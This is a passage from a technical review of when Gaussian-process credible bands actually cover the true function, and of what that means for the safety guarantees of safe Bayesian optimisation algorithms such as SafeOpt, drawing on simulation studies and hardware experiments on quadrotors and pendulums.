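where Uₙ(f) depends on how the squared coefficients of f compare with the prior variances. Over draws from the prior, Uₙ has mean 0 and variance 1. For almost every single draw, however, it takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values as n increases. Whenever it is very large, f lies outside the ball in nearly every repetition.

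The size of this effect can be calculated in Freedman's leading case, λᵢ = 1/i², where Fₙ is one eighth of Dₙ. For large n, a draw with Uₙ = 2 has coverage of about 84 per cent and one with Uₙ = −2 has about 99 per cent. Coverage falls to 5 per cent only when Uₙ reaches about 9, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ at any given large n. Such a failure is also small in absolute terms, because the standard deviation of T is much smaller than its mean. At n = 10,000, increasing the ball's radius by 10 per cent would raise the coverage for Uₙ = 9 above 90 per cent.

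So an engineer with the right prior has little reason to worry about these theorems. Freedman also proved that the posterior mean still converges to f in all these cases.

### Smoothness and length scale chosen from the data

An engineer rarely knows the order of f, so software often estimates the smoothness or the length scale by maximising the likelihood of the readings. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, analysed this procedure for the parameter α and balls in mean square. They constructed functions that the ball misses with probability tending to 1 along a sequence of sample sizes. The coefficients of such a function include long runs of zeros. When the data can resolve coefficients only up to the end of a run, the function looks smoother than it is, so the estimate of α is too large and the ball is too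 small.

A broad, smooth performance curve with a narrow dip at one resonance could mislead the procedure in the same way.

To exclude these cases, Szabó and colleagues require a *polished tail*: for some constants L₀, N₀ and ρ,

Σ_{i≥N} fᵢ² ≤ L₀ Σ_{N≤i≤ρN} fᵢ² for every N ≥ N₀.

This condition requires the coefficients just beyond any cut-off to account for a fixed share of everything beyond it. For functions that meet it, the coverage of a ball enlarged by a large enough constant factor tends to 1. Almost every prior sample meets the condition for some N₀. This is compatible with Freedman's result because the enlargement is large enough to allow for the fluctuations in Uₙ.

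Some such condition is unavoidable. Szabó and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Low that no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can in general guarantee coverage over a range of smoothness levels while keeping its regions as small as each level allows. They prove their theorems only for balls and say they believe regions of other shapes behave similarly. The V shows why an engineer should not rely on that belief when choosing an interval at one input.

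Coverage is worse with the squared-exponential kernel. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study a close relative of its prior, with variances e^(−i/a)/a, and choose a by maximum likelihood. A larger a corresponds to a shorter length scale. For every f whose squared coefficients stay between two fixed multiples of i^(−1−2β), the coverage of the credible ball tends to zero, even if its radius is enlarged by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n). Maximum likelihood gives too long a length scale, so the posterior mean is too smooth and the posterior too narrow. For analytic functions, which suit this prior, enlarging the radius by a constant factor is enough.

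Hadji and Szabó prove that two repairs work for balls: enlarging the radius by a multiple of log n, or multiplying the estimated a by log n and enlarging the radius by a constant. They then tried the ideas on pointwise intervals, using the ordinary squared-exponential kernel, inputs drawn at random from [0, 1] and a fixed function of order 1. The results for 1,000 readings, over 100 repetitions, were:

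| 95% interval | Coverage at x = 0.25 | Coverage at the peak, x = 0.319 | Coverage at x = 0.75 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length scale by maximum likelihood | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| The same, widened by log n | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Length scale shortened by log n | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |

With 100 readings, the standard interval already missed the peak 99 times out of 100. Hadji and Szabó prefer to shorten the length scale because that gives narrower intervals, but those intervals miss the peak half the time. The intervals in the table aren't enlarged by the constant their theorem requires, which might account for some of the failures. Since the prior treats f and −f alike, the same failure rates apply to a valley of the same shape, where an overly smooth estimate would be too high. Their plots show better results with a Matérn kernel, which they left out of the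 table because it took too long to compute.

### Recent results and the case of safe exploration

Newer work has extended the positive results mainly to averages of f. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) proves that intervals for an integral asymptotically have at least nominal coverage when the inputs follow a fixed, nearly even design, and exactly nominal coverage when the inputs are random. Baek and Papagiannouli (2024), in *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors*, obtain at least nominal coverage for continuous linear summaries of an unknown function in a differential equation. *Hyperparameter Selection via Early Stopping for Bayesian Semilinear PDEs* (2025) tunes the prior with an early-stopping rule and proves that coverage tends to 1 under smoothness conditions.

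It is easier for a Bayesian interval to contain the integral of f than its value at one input, because integration averages out the fine detail that causes the bias. The value at one input is not a continuous function of f in mean square, so a theorem about continuous summaries does not apply to it. An engineer could use an interval for the integral to assess a machine's average performance over a range of gains, but it would not show that any particular gain is safe.

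The calculations for the sequence model assume that the readings cover the inputs evenly and that their positions do not depend on the noise. A safe-exploration algorithm violates both assumptions. It measures only inside the current safe set, so its readings give less information about f just outside that set, where it must decide whether to expand. It also chooses inputs based on earlier noisy readings, so the formulas for bias and sampling variance no longer hold.

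These results assume large n, which is a further problem when a run has only a few dozen trials. Thirty readings with noise variance 0.01 correspond to n = 3,000. If they were evenly spaced over one gain, coverage at the bottom of the V would be 46 per cent under the sequence model, so coverage can be low at a corner even in a short run. With four gains and ν = 3/2, the same n implies that the data determine about n^(4/7) = 97 coefficients reasonably well, which is impossible with 30 readings.

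## Simulations with functions whose norm or prior is known

A simulation can test both kinds of guarantee in runs as short as those on a real machine, because the programmer who creates the test function knows its norm or prior. The results depend on how the programmer creates the functions, since every method produces some shapes more often than others.

### How to make a test function

*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) describes two ways to generate a function of known norm. One is a *kernel sum*, which works for any kernel. It takes the sum Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ) over 5 to 200 randomly chosen centres xᵢ, with standard normal weights αᵢ, and rescales it to have norm exactly B.

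A *basis-built function* is a weighted sum of functions from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, a set of mutually orthogonal functions of norm 1. For the squared-exponential kernel, the functions (x/ℓ)ⁿ exp(−x²/2ℓ²)/√(n!) from Karvonen's series form such a basis. Fiedler and colleagues pick between 5 and 50 of the first 50 terms at random, draw normal weights, and rescale the weights so that their squares add up to B², which gives the function an RKHS norm of B.

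Simulations that test the prior-sample assumption draw the function's values from the prior on a grid. Rescaling such a draw is a poor way to get a function with a small RKHS norm, because it flattens the function. On 1,000 points, reducing the norm from about 31.6 to 2 would shrink the function to about a sixteenth of its height.

At equal norm, basis-built functions make sharper turns than kernel sums. With many evenly spread centres, a kernel sum has nearly the same covariance, up to scale, as a prior sample with length scale √2 ℓ, because the products k(x, xᵢ)k(xᵢ, x′) add up to a multiple of exp(−(x − x′)²/4ℓ²). Averaged over the random selection, the covariance of a basis-built function is (B²/50)k(x, x′), which has the shorter length scale ℓ. Relative to its height, a basis-built function is therefore about 41 per cent steeper than a kernel sum.

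A basis-built function that uses all 50 terms is a prior sample whose series has been truncated and rescaled. With ℓ = 0.2 on [−1, 1], the omitted terms are negligible, and a truncated sample has a norm of about √50, or 7.1, before rescaling. A basis-built function of norm 10 therefore resembles a sample from a prior with 1.4 times the amplitude, although it satisfies the norm-ball assumption exactly.

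Neither method is likely to produce the worst function in the ball, whose entire norm comes from one dip that the readings miss. A random function of norm 10 built from a basis has its squared norm of 100 spread over 50 directions, so the direction of the dip accounts for only 2 on average. With exact readings, the resulting error is typically 1.4 posterior standard deviations, compared with 10 for the worst function.

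| Test function | Assumption it satisfies | Bias in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel sum rescaled to norm B | Norm-ball | Favours smooth functions |
| Basis-built function rescaled to norm B | Norm-ball | Bumpier, but rarely concentrates its norm in one dip |
| Prior draw on a grid | Prior-sample, at the grid points | Rarely includes functions that are unusual under the prior |

Tests on random functions can therefore show that a multiplier is too small, but not that it is large enough for every function in the ball. Fiedler and colleagues similarly warn against concluding from simulations that a bound is too conservative.

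The choice of generator affects safety directly when an algorithm uses generated functions to set B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* does this with kernel sums, choosing some of the weights so that each sum fits the readings and drawing the rest uniformly between −a and a. One illustration uses 500 centres and a = 1. Without the fitting step, such sums would have an expected squared norm of 500/3, or a norm of about 13, and doubling a would double the norm. An engineer who cannot justify a value of B would therefore still need to justify the choice of a.

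### Bands tested on functions of norm 2

Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions of norm 2 on [−1, 1]. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 50 readings at random inputs, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. They then checked whether the band contained the function at all 1,000 grid points. To their knowledge, nobody had run this kind of test before.

With the correct kernel and B = 2, the band never failed for kernel sums from either the squared-exponential kernel or the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, both with ℓ = 0.2. At δ = 0.1, the theorem would have allowed 50,000 failures in the 500,000 data sets for each kernel. The average multiplier for the squared-exponential kernel was 4.20 at δ = 0.1 and 4.88 at δ = 0.0001.

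These multipliers are smaller than the theory requires. The 2021 formula lacks the factor 1/√λ, which the same group's 2024 paper includes. The software used λ = 0.5, so the multiplier at δ = 0.1 should have been at least 5.1. The band contained every function even with the smaller multipliers, so a wider band would have too.

They then lowered the multiplier β in steps to 2. The band still never failed for the Matérn kernel, but for the squared-exponential kernel it failed much more often than the allowed 1 per cent when β was close to 2, especially on basis-built functions. An engineer who had tested β = 2 only on Matérn kernel sums would have concluded that it was safe.

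The method of generation mattered even more when the length scale was wrong. With true functions from ℓ = 0.2 and an assumed ℓ of 0.5, every function lies outside the RKHS of the assumed kernel, so no value of B is valid. Yet the band did not fail more often than allowed on any of the kernel sums. On basis-built functions it did:

| Allowed failure probability δ | Average multiplier | Functions on which the band failed too often |
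|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 2 of 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 | 6 of 50 |
| 0.001 | 4.41 | 12 of 50 |
| 0.0001 | 4.64 | 13 of 50 |

The count rises because the allowed failure rate falls by a factor of 1,000 while the multiplier grows by only a fifth. Restoring the missing factor might eliminate some of these failures. In the opposite case, with a true ℓ of 0.5 and an assumed ℓ of 0.2, the band never failed, as the theory predicts for an underestimated length scale.

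Fiedler and colleagues also derived a band that allows for a wrong kernel, and it contained every function in every repetition. But its average width was about 95. A function of norm 2 always stays between −2 and 2, so the band added nothing to what the norm bound already implied.

The paper's last example is a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction term. After 100 readings, the band let a controller use a much larger set of states than it could under the original assumption that friction lies within ±7. However, the friction term was a random function of norm 2 rather than the friction curve from the original example. The simulation therefore shows that a controller can use the band, but not that real friction satisfies the norm-ball assumption.

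### Average failure rates and individual functions

In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues repeated the coverage test under harder conditions. They built 100 functions of norm 10 from the squared-exponential basis, with a length scale of 0.14 on [0, 1], and simulated 10,000 data sets for each. Every data set had 100 readings at random inputs with noise variance 0.01, and the software used the correct kernel and noise variance. (The preprint by Fiedler and colleagues reports the same results but says that the functions covered [−2, 2] while the readings came only from [0, 1]. That would be a much harsher test.)

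With β = 2, the band failed on an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882. If every function had the same failure rate, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 45. The largest standard deviation possible with this mean is about 4,450, which would occur if the band failed on every data set for some functions and on none for the rest. Since the reported value is close to this maximum, the band must have been reliable for many functions and failed on most data sets for others.

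The mean and standard deviation also imply that, for at least one function, the band failed on at least 8,000 of the 10,000 data sets. If the band fails once on a randomly chosen function, it has about an 82 per cent chance of failing again on a fresh data set from the same function. The probability that it fails on three data sets in a row from a randomly chosen function is at least 18 per cent, whereas treating the runs as independent would give 2 per cent.

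The 27 per cent average therefore reflects how the functions were generated more than how any one machine behaves. It estimates the failure rate over a population of machines whose functions resemble the generated ones. The norm-ball guarantee applies to each function separately, so a single function with a failure rate above δ is enough to show that β = 2 does not meet it.

### Unsafe trials and runs that never start

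A band can miss the function without causing an accident, for instance if the function lies above the band or the miss is far from the safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of norm 10. They set the threshold h at 0.2 standard deviations below each function's mean, which makes a large part of the range unsafe. They also gave SafeOpt a limit on the slope, 10 per cent above the steepest slope they measured on a fine grid.

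On one hard function, SafeOpt made an unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2. With the multiplier from the norm-ball theory and δ = 0.01, it did so in 1,338 runs with B set to 2.5, and in none with B set to the true norm of 10. This function was chosen because it showed many violations, but selection cannot explain the result for B = 2.5, because if every function had a true failure rate of 1 per cent, the worst of 100 would typically show about 125 failures in 10,000 runs.

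The results for all 100 functions show how much performance the algorithm lost by staying safe. Performance here is how far the value of the algorithm's final choice rose from the threshold towards the function's maximum.

| Setting | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
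| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Safety from slope and noise limits only | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

In the row for B = 2.5, the average of 0.859 per cent is below the allowed 1 per cent, so the algorithm would have passed a test based only on averages, despite being unsafe in 13 per cent of runs on one function. This happened even though the multiplier was larger than the constants of 2 to 4 in common use. With R² = λ, the determinant form already gives 6.2 after the first reading.

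With the correct B, SafeOpt was safe in all one million runs, but 30 per cent never started. A single reading with noise variance 0.01 leaves a posterior standard deviation of 0.10 at the starting input. This puts the lower bound about 0.2 below the posterior mean with β = 2, 1.4 below with B = 10 and 2.4 below with B = 20. If the starting input's safety margin is smaller than this gap, SafeOpt cannot certify any neighbouring input from the first reading. Engineers rarely know B and may set it generously, but doubling the correct value more than doubled the share of runs that never started.

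The last row shows the group's own alternative, whose safety check does not use the norm. The comparison favours this alternative somewhat because it was given a nearly exact slope limit.

### A length scale four times too long

Fiedler and colleagues also tested a wrong length scale on kernel sums of norm 10, built from a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2. They gave the software a length scale four times the true one but kept the norm bound B at 10. For this kernel, the longer length scale can multiply a function's norm by up to 8, so a function of norm 10 may need a B as high as 80.

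They report unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the worst function cannot have a lower failure rate than the average. A misplaced decimal point could explain this, for example if the average were 1.257 per cent, but the preprint and the published version give the same two numbers and neither version confirms it. If at least one of the two figures is correct, the worst function failed in at least 9.4 per cent of runs, over nine times the rate that δ = 0.01 allows.

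When they instead assumed a length scale one fifth of the true one, performance suffered more. They also used a squared-exponential kernel with the correct length scale on the Matérn functions and saw almost no change in performance. This is surprising in theory, because those functions lie outside the squared-exponential RKHS, so B = 10 was invalid. But they do not report how many trials were unsafe in this case, so the result does not show that the mismatch is harmless for safety.

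### Functions drawn from the prior

Srinivas and colleagues tested their algorithm on 30 functions sampled from a Gaussian-process prior with a squared-exponential kernel and ℓ = 0.2, on 1,000 points in [0, 1]. They ran 1,000 rounds on each function, with δ = 0.1, and found that dividing β² by 5 improved the algorithm's performance. They chose this factor by cross-validation. It reduces the multiplier β from 4.4 to 2.0 in the first round and from 6.9 to 3.1 in the last, which is close to the range that practitioners use.

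The smaller multiplier does not preserve the guarantee. In the first round, the band is ±β around zero. By the level-crossing formula, the probability that a sample leaves this band somewhere on [0, 1] is about 0.01 per cent for β = 4.4 and about 25 per cent for β = 2.0. The proof allows 6 per cent in that round, which β = 2.6 would achieve. The theorem's multiplier is therefore much larger than necessary for such smooth functions, but dividing its square by 5 makes it too small.

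Regret barely reflects this kind of failure, because an algorithm that chooses inputs by their upper bounds incurs no extra regret when the function falls below the band. Averaging over 30 samples also hides rare bad cases. If the algorithm fails on 5 per cent of functions, there is a 21 per cent chance that it fails on none of the 30.

### Crossing the functions with the bands

The two groups' results are hard to compare because they used different functions, bands and measures of success. Fiedler and colleagues did not test prior draws, and Srinivas and colleagues' synthetic test did not include functions of fixed norm. A crossed experiment would run the same SafeOpt loop on both kinds of function with both kinds of band, keeping the kernel, noise, grid, threshold rule and starting margin the same. It should also include functions that dip where the algorithm is likely to make an early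 trial, since randomly generated functions rarely dip there.

The theory already predicts some of the results:

| Test function | Band with the Bayesian multiplier | Band with the norm-ball multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Prior draws | Fails on at most a share δ on average, but may fail repeatedly on some functions | Not covered by the norm-ball theorem; fails on at most a share δ on average if its multiplier is never below the Bayesian one |
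| Random functions of norm B | No guarantee; the failure rate has to be measured | Fails with probability at most δ on each function |
| Dips of norm B | Can fail if the multiplier is below B | Fails with probability at most δ on each function |

The two types of function should also have similar heights, so that an effect of height isn't mistaken for an effect of type. With B = 7.1, functions built from 50 basis terms have about the same average height as prior draws with variance 1. With B = 10, they would be 1.4 times as high, and the Bayesian band might fail for that reason alone.

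Each function needs many runs with fresh noise, because one run per function can estimate only the average failure rate across functions. If 300 runs on one function produce no failure, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Similarly, 300 prior draws have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one function of a kind that makes up 1 per cent of the prior. Testing 300 functions in each of the table's six cells, with 300 runs per function, would take 540,000 runs, about half as many as Fiedler and colleagues used for one row of their SafeOpt results. For each function, the experiment should record how often the band fails, how often the algorithm makes an unsafe trial and how often it never starts.

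## What measured data and physical experiments can show

An engineer with a real machine can only take measurements and, unlike the programmer of a simulation, does not know the safety function's norm or prior. The noisy measurements from a short tuning run will not show whether the function is a prior sample or an RKHS function, although enough exact measurements would.

### The norm implied by exact readings

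Suppose the readings are exact and the software also fits the kernel's amplitude, replacing k by s²k and choosing the s that makes the readings most probable. As Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) show in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, the best value is

ŝ = ‖μ‖ₖ / √n.

Here ‖μ‖ₖ is the grid norm from the earlier proofs. As n grows, this norm levels off for an RKHS function, so the fitted scale ŝ falls towards zero like 1/√n. For a prior sample, the norm grows like √n, so ŝ settles at a constant. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023) prove in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* that this constant is the true amplitude for almost every path of Brownian motion.

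For the Brownian kernel and evenly spaced readings, the table compares the fixed function 0.7 sin(2πx) on [0, 1] with Brownian paths.

| Exact readings | Norm of μ for the sine | Fitted scale for the sine | Typical norm of μ for a path | Fitted scale for 95% of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 0.97 | 3.2 | 0.57 to 1.43 |
| 100 | 3.11 | 0.31 | 10 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.11 | 0.10 | 31.6 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

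The sine's fitted scale is 0.97 with ten readings, which looks like near-perfect agreement with the prior. With 100 readings it falls to 0.31, and the mismatch is clear. Naslidnyk and colleagues also study leave-one-out cross-validation, which chooses the scale by predicting each reading from all the others. It gives 0.046 for the same 100 readings, so it distinguishes a smooth function from a prior sample with fewer readings.

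However, the test can only sort functions that are known to be of one kind or the other. Naslidnyk and colleagues also test sin(10x) plus a single jump of height 1, which is neither a Brownian path nor a member of the RKHS. Its fitted scale still tends to 1, as it does for a standard Brownian path, so an engineer would wrongly conclude that the prior fits. With 1,000 readings, the estimate midway between the two readings on either side of the jump is wrong by about 0.5, or 32 times the posterior standard deviation of 0.016 at that point.

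A corner in f can cause the same confusion. Karvonen and colleagues prove that the scale ŝ changes like n^((α−β)/d − 1/2), up to logarithmic factors, when the kernel's RKHS has Sobolev order α and f has order exactly β, with β no larger than α. A V-shaped function has order 3/2. With one input and a kernel of order 2, the exponent is zero, so the scale stays roughly constant, as it would for a prior sample. For this kind of function, the Bayesian interval at the corner had only 31 per cent coverage. A constant scale is also not evidence that f is random. Karvonen gives the example of setting every Zₙ to 1 in the power series for the squared-exponential kernel. This gives a fixed function whose squared coefficients average 1, like those of a sample.

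A falling scale does not prove that f is in the RKHS either. The constant function 1 is outside the squared-exponential RKHS, but Xu and Stein proved in 2017 that its fitted variance ŝ² falls like 1/√n. Karvonen and colleagues print this result as a formula for ŝ, but it holds for ŝ². The squared norm of μ is close to √(2n/π), so the norm is only about 2.8 after 100 exact readings and 5.0 after 1,000, and it would be easy to mistake such slow growth for levelling off.

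### What noise hides

The calculation in the table fails when the readings are noisy, because a function that passes through every reading also fits the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the expected squared norm of μ rises by 0.01n(2n − 1). At 1,000 readings, the norm is about 141 for the sine and 145 for a Brownian path, a difference slightly smaller than the variation between repetitions.

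The engineer can allow for the noise by using

Q = yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

instead of yᵀK⁻¹y. Q is the sum of the squared prediction errors made during the run, each divided by its predicted variance. If f comes from the assumed prior and the noise is normal, Q has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. After 30 trials, a value above 43.8 therefore counts against the prior at the 5 per cent level.

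Q can also test the norm-ball assumption, because it is the smallest value of Σᵢ(yᵢ − g(xᵢ))²/λ + ‖g‖ₖ² over all RKHS functions g. Under this assumption, taking g = f shows that Q is at most B² plus the sum of squared noise divided by λ. For 30 readings, the noise term is below 43.8 with 95 per cent probability, so the engineer can reject B = 2 if Q exceeds 47.8. Every prior sample violates B = 2, but only about 2 per cent of them produce a Q that large.

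A better test would detect more violations, but every test has limited power. Cutting off the periodic samples of order 2 after frequency 10 puts them in the RKHS. In the sequence model, with the equivalent of 30 readings of noise variance 0.01, any test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will detect the missing part at most 20 per cent of the time, on average over the prior. More readings would expose this cut, but any fixed number would fail to expose a cut at a sufficiently high frequency. Whether f belongs to the RKHS depends on an infinite tail of coefficients, and the data determine only the first few.

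Measurements can refute a specific RKHS norm bound or Gaussian-process prior. If the kernel has variance 1, the sensor noise has standard deviation 0.1 and a reading comes back as 10, then a norm bound of B = 2 is almost certainly wrong. A run of large prediction errors can rule out a prior with a particular length scale and amplitude. But passing these checks doesn't show that the safety function satisfies the norm bound or is a sample from the prior.

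### Estimating the norm from data

Engineers rarely know B, so some recent algorithms try to estimate it. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) start from the norm of the posterior mean. In their simulations, this norm approaches the true norm from below as readings fill the domain, so using it directly as B would make the band too narrow. They train a neural network on simulated functions of known norm to predict the final value from the sequence of norms so far and how densely the algorithm has sampled.

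The network gives no guarantee, so the method adds a second step. It generates random RKHS functions that fit the data, averages their norms and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to differ from its expectation. The result exceeds the true norm with high probability if the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. This condition is itself an upper bound on the true norm, which is most of what the engineer wanted to know. Hoeffding's inequality covers only the error from averaging a finite number of random functions, and generating more of them can make that error as small as one likes.

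*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* replaces this condition with the assumption that the norm of f and the norms of the generated functions are independent draws from one distribution. The method generates 1,000 functions, sorts them by norm and can discard nearly 80 of the largest before taking the next norm as B. With 99 per cent confidence, the chance that the norm of f exceeds this B is then at most 10 per cent. In a test on 200 simulated functions, B was too low twice. The test was easy, however, because the true norms all lay between 1 and 10, while the generated functions typically had norms of about 13 before fitting.

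Both algorithms also estimate separate norms for smaller regions around the data, because f may be much rougher where the machine is unsafe. For example, if each step multiplies a system's state by a, the state slowly dies away for a = 0.9999 and grows without limit for a = 1.0001, so a tiny change in a causes a large change in the score. Using a norm for the safe region alone lets the algorithm be less cautious than if the norm had to cover this sharp change. But the example also gives a reason to distrust the estimate, because readings from the safe side may not reveal the sharp change, and the algorithm needs B to decide whether to step beyond its current data.

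Fitting the amplitude ŝ raises a similar problem. With exact readings, the error at x can be as large as ‖f − μ‖ₖ σ(x), where ‖f − μ‖ₖ² = ‖f‖ₖ² − ‖μ‖ₖ². If ‖μ‖ₖ² is half of ‖f‖ₖ² after n = 100 readings, the error can reach ‖μ‖ₖ σ(x). Since ŝ = ‖μ‖ₖ/√n, that is 10 fitted standard deviations. Karvonen and colleagues prove that for functions in the RKHS this overconfidence can grow no faster than √n, a rate they call "slow". Even so, a tuning run with β = 3 could certify an unsafe input.

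### What the hardware studies assumed and what they ran

Researchers have tested several of these algorithms on real robots. The first well-known experiments used quadrotors and were reported in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*. Two recent studies used a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm that swings horizontally. In both, the algorithm tuned two gains of the controller that has to keep the pendulum upright. The later study is *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026).

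| Experiment | Assumption about f | What the probability ranges over | Multiplier run | Trials and violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotors, 2015 and 2016 | RKHS norm at most a known B | Noise | 2 | – |
| Furuta pendulum, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* | In the RKHS, with a norm distributed like those of generated functions | Generated functions, f and noise | Estimated B plus a noise term | 30 trials, none unsafe |
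| Furuta pendulum, Tokmak and colleagues | A draw from the same distribution as the simulated functions | Simulated functions and f | None; the band is the envelope of simulated functions | 20 trials, none unsafe |

The safety theorem behind the quadrotor studies assumes an RKHS function and needs a multiplier that depends on B, but Stenger and colleagues report that both studies set β = 2. Only the assumption of a Gaussian-process prior could justify that value, and even with the right prior it is enough for only two trials at the 95 per cent level, not a whole run. Stenger and colleagues say that such settings often invalidate the guarantees but can still produce usefully cautious behaviour. They also mention a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, again with β = 2, that did report safety violations and attributed them to wrong kernel settings.

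*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* repeats the pattern in simulated mobile networks. It models the unknown functions with a Gaussian process, claims formal safety guarantees and sets β = 2. Its formula multiplies the standard deviation by √β, so the multiplier is only 1.41, which allows a 7.9 per cent chance of an accident in each trial even if the prior is right. The paper justifies this value by search performance, saying that the search explores too much with higher values and gets stuck with lower ones. It also rescales every function using its true minimum and maximum, which the simulator provides but a real network's operator would have to guess.

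The 2025 pendulum study computes a multiplier from a theorem, but its printed formulas are inconsistent. The posterior uses λ = 0.0001, the variance of noise with standard deviation 0.01, while the noise term in the multiplier corresponds to λ = 0.01. After the first reading, this term is 0.37, but the determinant form with λ = 0.0001 requires 4.3. If the software follows the printed formulas, the band is valid only if the study overestimates B by enough to make up the difference.

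Even with that corrected, the paper's settings guarantee only that the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, and this holds with 99 per cent confidence over the generated functions. The 10 per cent allowed for a wrong B applies to the draw of f, so repeated runs on the same pendulum would not average it out.

The 2026 study drops the RKHS norm and treats f as a random function. For the hardware run, Tokmak and colleagues simulated functions as weighted sums of Matérn bumps with ν = 3/2 on a grid of 10,201 gain settings, using normally distributed weights. A weighted sum of fixed functions with jointly normal weights is a draw from a Gaussian process. The method allows many other distributions, but this experiment still relied on the assumption that f is a sample from a Gaussian-process prior, with its own kernel. The safety limits kept the arm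 within 90 degrees of its centre position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright.

With the paper's settings, this guarantee means that each new trial, taken alone, is safe with probability at least 90 per cent. The union bound gives no useful guarantee for 20 trials together, because their allowed failure probabilities add up to 200 per cent. If the trials were independent and each had the full 10 per cent chance of failing, all 20 would be safe only 12 per cent of the time. All 20 were safe, which suggests that the band was wider than its guarantee required, or that the pendulum was easy to keep safe.

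### Why a clean run says so little

Each of the two classical theorems guarantees that, if its own assumption holds, a run will be accident-free with probability at least 95 per cent (for δ = 0.05). Observing one accident-free run can therefore favour either assumption over the other by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

Trials should not be counted in place of runs, because the algorithm chooses its trials, often close to inputs it has already tried, and they all depend on the same f. If 30 trials were independent and equally risky, 30 safe outcomes would show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per trial is below 9.5 per cent, but trials within a run don't meet those conditions. A run can also stay safe because no unsafe input was within reach. In the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, 71 per cent of runs with β = 2 had no unsafe trial even on the hardest function.

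An engineer needs 59 runs without a safety violation to check a 95 per cent guarantee with 95 per cent confidence. For the norm-ball guarantee, the runs must be fresh starts on one rig. For the prior-sample guarantee, the engineer must run each of 59 rigs from the same production line once. At 30 trials per run, either experiment takes 1,770 trials. Neither would show whether the safety function f has a finite RKHS norm.

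Prediction errors are more informative than accidents because every trial produces a prediction error. If a study published its readings, posterior means and standard deviations in order, others could calculate Q and check whether the errors were larger than the prior allows. This check would not test the band outside the safe set, because the algorithm takes no readings there.

### Safety without a norm bound or a Gaussian prior

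An engineer can avoid both assumptions by relying on a different one. The Lipschitz-only algorithm of Fiedler and colleagues assumes a limit L on the slope of f and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at x₀, it treats x as safe if

y − E − L|x − x₀| ≥ h.

If both limits are right, every trial is certain to be safe, and the Gaussian process only helps to choose which safe input to try. For the cart, with L = 0.25, E = 0.1, h = 0 and a reading of 1, the algorithm may move up to 3.6 from the starting gain. Engineers can at least relate a slope to the machine's behaviour. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating L from a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, though they admit that this is not trivial. They cite an application to a car's steering controller. However, no L is valid if f has a jump.

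Online conformal prediction, as Zhang and colleagues use it, widens the band after unsafe trials and narrows it after safe ones, so that the share of unsafe trials stays below a level the user chooses. It does not need a slope limit or a correct prior, but it does need reliable feedback on whether each trial was safe. A target of 10 per cent allows three unsafe trials in 30, which may be acceptable if an unsafe trial means a dropped phone call, but not if it means a crashed drone.

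The function-based method of the 2026 pendulum study treats f as random but does not require it to be Gaussian. The user supplies a program that generates functions consistent with the readings, and the band runs from the lowest to the highest of them at each input. In the paper's main example, 28 of 674 generated functions touch the edge of the band somewhere. If f is one more draw from the same program, it is as likely as any of the other 674 to be higher or lower than all the others at some input. Its chance of leaving the band is therefore roughly 28 in 675, or 4 per cent. After allowing for random variation in the generated functions, the theorem guarantees a chance of at most 10 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. An older version of the theorem, which does not take into account how many functions touch the edge, would need 21,338 functions for the same guarantee.

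The program can generate functions with jumps, which no continuous kernel's RKHS contains. Tokmak and colleagues demonstrate this with step-shaped basis functions and heavy-tailed weights. But the guarantee still holds only on average over functions, so for a single machine it has the same weakness as the prior-sample guarantee. It also requires f to follow the program's distribution after the readings as well as before them. The requirement after the readings is a separate assumption because, as Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge, their way of fitting the functions to noisy data does not generally produce the Bayesian posterior.

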